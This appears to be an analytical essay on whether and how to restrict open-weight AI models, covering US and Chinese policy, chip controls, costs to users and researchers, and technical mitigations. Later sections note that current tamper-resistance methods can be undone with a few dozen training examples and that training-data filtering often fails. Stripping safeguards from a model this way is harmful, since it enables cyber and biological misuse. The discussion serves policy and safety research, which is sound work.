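A ban on publishing the weights of models above some level of ability would bind developers within reach of its country's courts, which in the United States include Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines. But the open-weight models that did best in recent hacking tests, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are Chinese, and copies of both are already all over the world.

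MacCarthy opposes a general ban but thinks a government could enforce one on models that fail a safety test. People download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these. According to *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, so the main site for sharing open weights belongs to an American company with a great deal to lose.

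MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control and to the law against child abuse images. The second comparison is closer because those images, unlike guns, are files that anyone can copy for free. The law has removed them from ordinary websites but hasn't eliminated them. A ban on a dangerous model would probably work about as well. It would stop most casual users but barely delay a determined criminal. Even Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file takes only about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection, and file-sharing networks have no owner whom a court could order to remove it.

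R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls an ability or only controls "who can use it easily". For a state's hackers, it clearly controls only ease of use. But ease of use is most of what a model offers a novice who wants to make a pathogen, so making access harder has some value in itself.

A ban in one country also becomes less useful over time, while its cost continues. Suppose an American model would help criminals do $100 million of damage a month and would bring lawful American users $50 million a month in benefits. Washington bans its release and the use of anything similar. Four months later a Chinese company publishes an equivalent model, and criminals switch to it at once:

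| How long the ban lasts | Harm prevented | Benefits lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million gained |
| 8 months | $400 million | $400 million | No gain or loss |
| 24 months | $400 million | $1,200 million | $800 million lost |

These figures are invented, and they leave out anything defenders do with the four months, which could be the most valuable part. But they show why a national ban should end, or at least be reviewed, once an equivalent model is available elsewhere, because the ban then restrains only the people who obey it.

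### What Beijing decides

China's government could stop the release of the strongest open-weight models far more easily than Washington could, because Chinese companies make them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing can prevent a release by legal or other means. He infers that Beijing didn't regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and openness but also called for security and control. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

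China has begun to consider limits. In July the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, saying they were meant partly to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

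The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It is much more lenient on open weights, requiring only a simplified licence for open-source exports and exempting anything already public. CNAS saw a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. That may prove right, but a simplified licence could involve anything from filling in a form to a government veto, and the final rules had not yet been issued when the public consultation closed on November 15.

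Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to settle on a tiered system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside China. This would in effect be a capability threshold, and it would bind Chinese developers, which American law can't. It would not protect anyone from the Chinese state. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's military, and no rule about open release affects such a model.

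Beijing also has reasons to keep releases open, since open releases attract customers and investors and help Chinese technology spread abroad. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this policy, because the state already monitors the networks dissidents would need to reach anyone. He thinks a serious cyber threat to China's own interests would be more likely to change it.

The United States and China opened a dialogue on advanced AI in September that includes a channel for reporting incidents. MacCarthy thinks Washington would have more to bargain with if it required safety tests for any model sold in the American market. Washington exempts open-weight models from its own review, so it asks nothing of Chinese developers.

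### Chips, Macs and gaming cards

The US government can slow Chinese developers without China's help by limiting their supply of data-centre chips. This delays new models but doesn't affect those already published. Developers evade the limits by smuggling chips, renting computers in other countries, and distilling American models. Michael Kratsios of the White House has accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of obtaining restricted chips directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. If that is true, the controls made Kimi K3 more expensive to develop but didn't stop Moonshot from developing it.

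Chip limits may even encourage open release. Webster notes that Chinese companies lack the computing power to serve many customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve them instead. A developer with plenty of chips would have more reason to keep its best model closed and sell access to it.

Controlling what people run at home would be difficult because millions of people already own a Mac or a gaming PC that can run a small model. A graphics card also does much the same arithmetic for a language model as for a game. A government would have to license buyers, register machines that people already own, or make manufacturers install a lock that detects and blocks banned models. In 2021 Nvidia tried a far simpler lock, which slowed down some gaming cards when they were used to mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released software that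 removed the limit, and outsiders later defeated the lock on other cards too. Detecting a renamed and quantized derivative of a banned model would be much harder than detecting one well-known mining calculation.

Nobody prominent in this dispute seems to propose limiting what people may run on their own graphics cards. American export rules have covered top gaming cards since 2023, when Nvidia had to make a slower version of its RTX 4090 for China. The Chip Security Act is one of several chip bills still before Congress. The version introduced in 2025 would have required location checks on export-controlled chips, which included the strongest gaming cards. Both measures are meant to keep cards out of China, not to restrict how owners use them.

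Even campaigners who want to halt frontier AI focus on large clusters of chips. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that would require international monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 at the time. A gaming PC falls far below that limit, and so would the four linked Macs that can run Kimi K3.

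That limit suits the treaty's purpose of preventing anyone from secretly training a more powerful model. Training takes far more computing than answering one person's questions, so a limit high enough to exempt home computers also lets people run whatever weights they already have. In practice, a government that wants to limit what runs on home computers has to act before developers publish the weights.

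### What restrictions would cost

Restrictions differ as much in their drawbacks as in their benefits. Testing a model before release takes a few weeks and some money. A ban, or a licence that few developers can get, would take away users' privacy and independence and leave fewer people in control of the most capable AI.

In the Journal of Democracy essay, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes a dissident who needs an AI assistant to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a closed model, its developer can read her questions, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Closed services also usually require a card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. If she runs a model on her own computer, she doesn't have to send her questions to a developer or have a bank card.

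This is a strong argument against restricting the models people can run at home today. A threshold set for cyberattack or biology would affect few of those models, and planning a protest requires neither ability. But Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants that activists need. As small models improve, some useful ones may cross a threshold, and activists would then have to do without them. Webster's point about monitored networks also applies to a dissident who uses a private model, since the authorities may still see the messages she sends to other people.

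Businesses and governments have a similar reason to want their own copies. In June, a decision in Washington led Anthropic to switch off its two models for customers around the world. The government reversed the decision, but according to Lawfare the lost trust will be difficult to repair. A Japanese laboratory began advertising frontier ability "without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Meyers (2026) raises the same concern in *Where the Weight Lies*, calling it digital sovereignty. A ban on open weights would make every country without a leading developer depend on the few that have one.

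Restrictions would also hinder research, because outside scientists can examine a model's inner workings only if they have the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Vetted access could preserve much of this work, though it would favour scientists at well-known institutions.

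Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and give up leadership in open models to other countries. The signatories of the letter Microsoft published make much the same argument about competition. The warning is well founded for a general ban. If restrictions applied only above a threshold, companies could still build on the many models below it, and those would hold down the price of everyday AI. Closed developers would face less competition only for the most demanding work, though they may make most of their profit there.

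Even a carefully drafted restriction would concentrate power. Barring the release of weights above a threshold of dangerous ability leaves the most powerful models with a few companies and the governments that can pressure them. Someone who fears an abusive government more than terrorism could reasonably reject a threshold for that reason. The objection is weaker against a short delay than an indefinite one, because after a short delay the public gets the same weights. It is also weaker where open weights don't spread power widely anyway. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but those who can run it independently are mostly companies, governments and rich people.

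### Making the weights themselves safer

Developers could avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing models that lack the dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute tried this with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, by removing material related to biological threats from a model's training data. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering the data this way could be over ten times more effective than defences added after training at resisting later attempts to train the model for harmful uses.

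The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. It also removed many harmless documents, which the researchers accepted to save computing. A larger or more efficient model may need stricter filtering, since it might learn from whatever the filter misses.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that filtering seems to work when developers remove a whole field of knowledge, but not when they remove a niche topic or try to change a behavior such as rudeness. Wallace and colleagues found the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective. Hacking is the hardest case, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did well in AISI's simulated attacks even though Moonshot had filtered its training data. Successful filtering also makes the model worse for biologists with legitimate uses.

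Modular training might solve that last problem. The developer arranges training so that dangerous knowledge collects in one removable part of the model, then publishes the weights without that part and keeps the complete version for vetted scientists. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested one such method, selective gradient masking. Training on text labelled as dangerous changes only a reserved set of weights, which the developer later deletes. This tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because unlabelled dangerous text also tends to affect the reserved weights. But the researchers tested models with at most a few hundred million weights, and Kimi K3 has about ten thousand times as many. Someone could also steal or leak the complete version.

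Tamper resistance is a third approach, in which the developer trains a model so that later harmful training fails. It would be the most convenient solution, since developers could add it to a finished model, but it works worst. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. A realistic aim is to make tampering take weeks of computing instead of minutes, which would stop most amateurs, though not a government.

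### Staged release and outside defences

Staged release, as in the tiered plan from Özcan and colleagues, lets a developer withhold the weights if limited use reveals a danger. But in a few weeks of supervised use, the developer will see the problems that honest users run into and learn little about what criminals would try in private.

Defences outside the model also work against closed models and against weights that people have already downloaded, which no restriction on open weights can do. Screening DNA orders, updating software faster and delaying suspicious payments all work without anyone knowing which model a criminal used.

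These defences can fail if even one person who has to apply them is careless. A terrorist needs only one supplier that doesn't screen its orders, or a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory, and hackers look for computers that nobody has updated. Governments could make DNA screening compulsory, and that rule would bind far fewer people than any limit on downloading weights.
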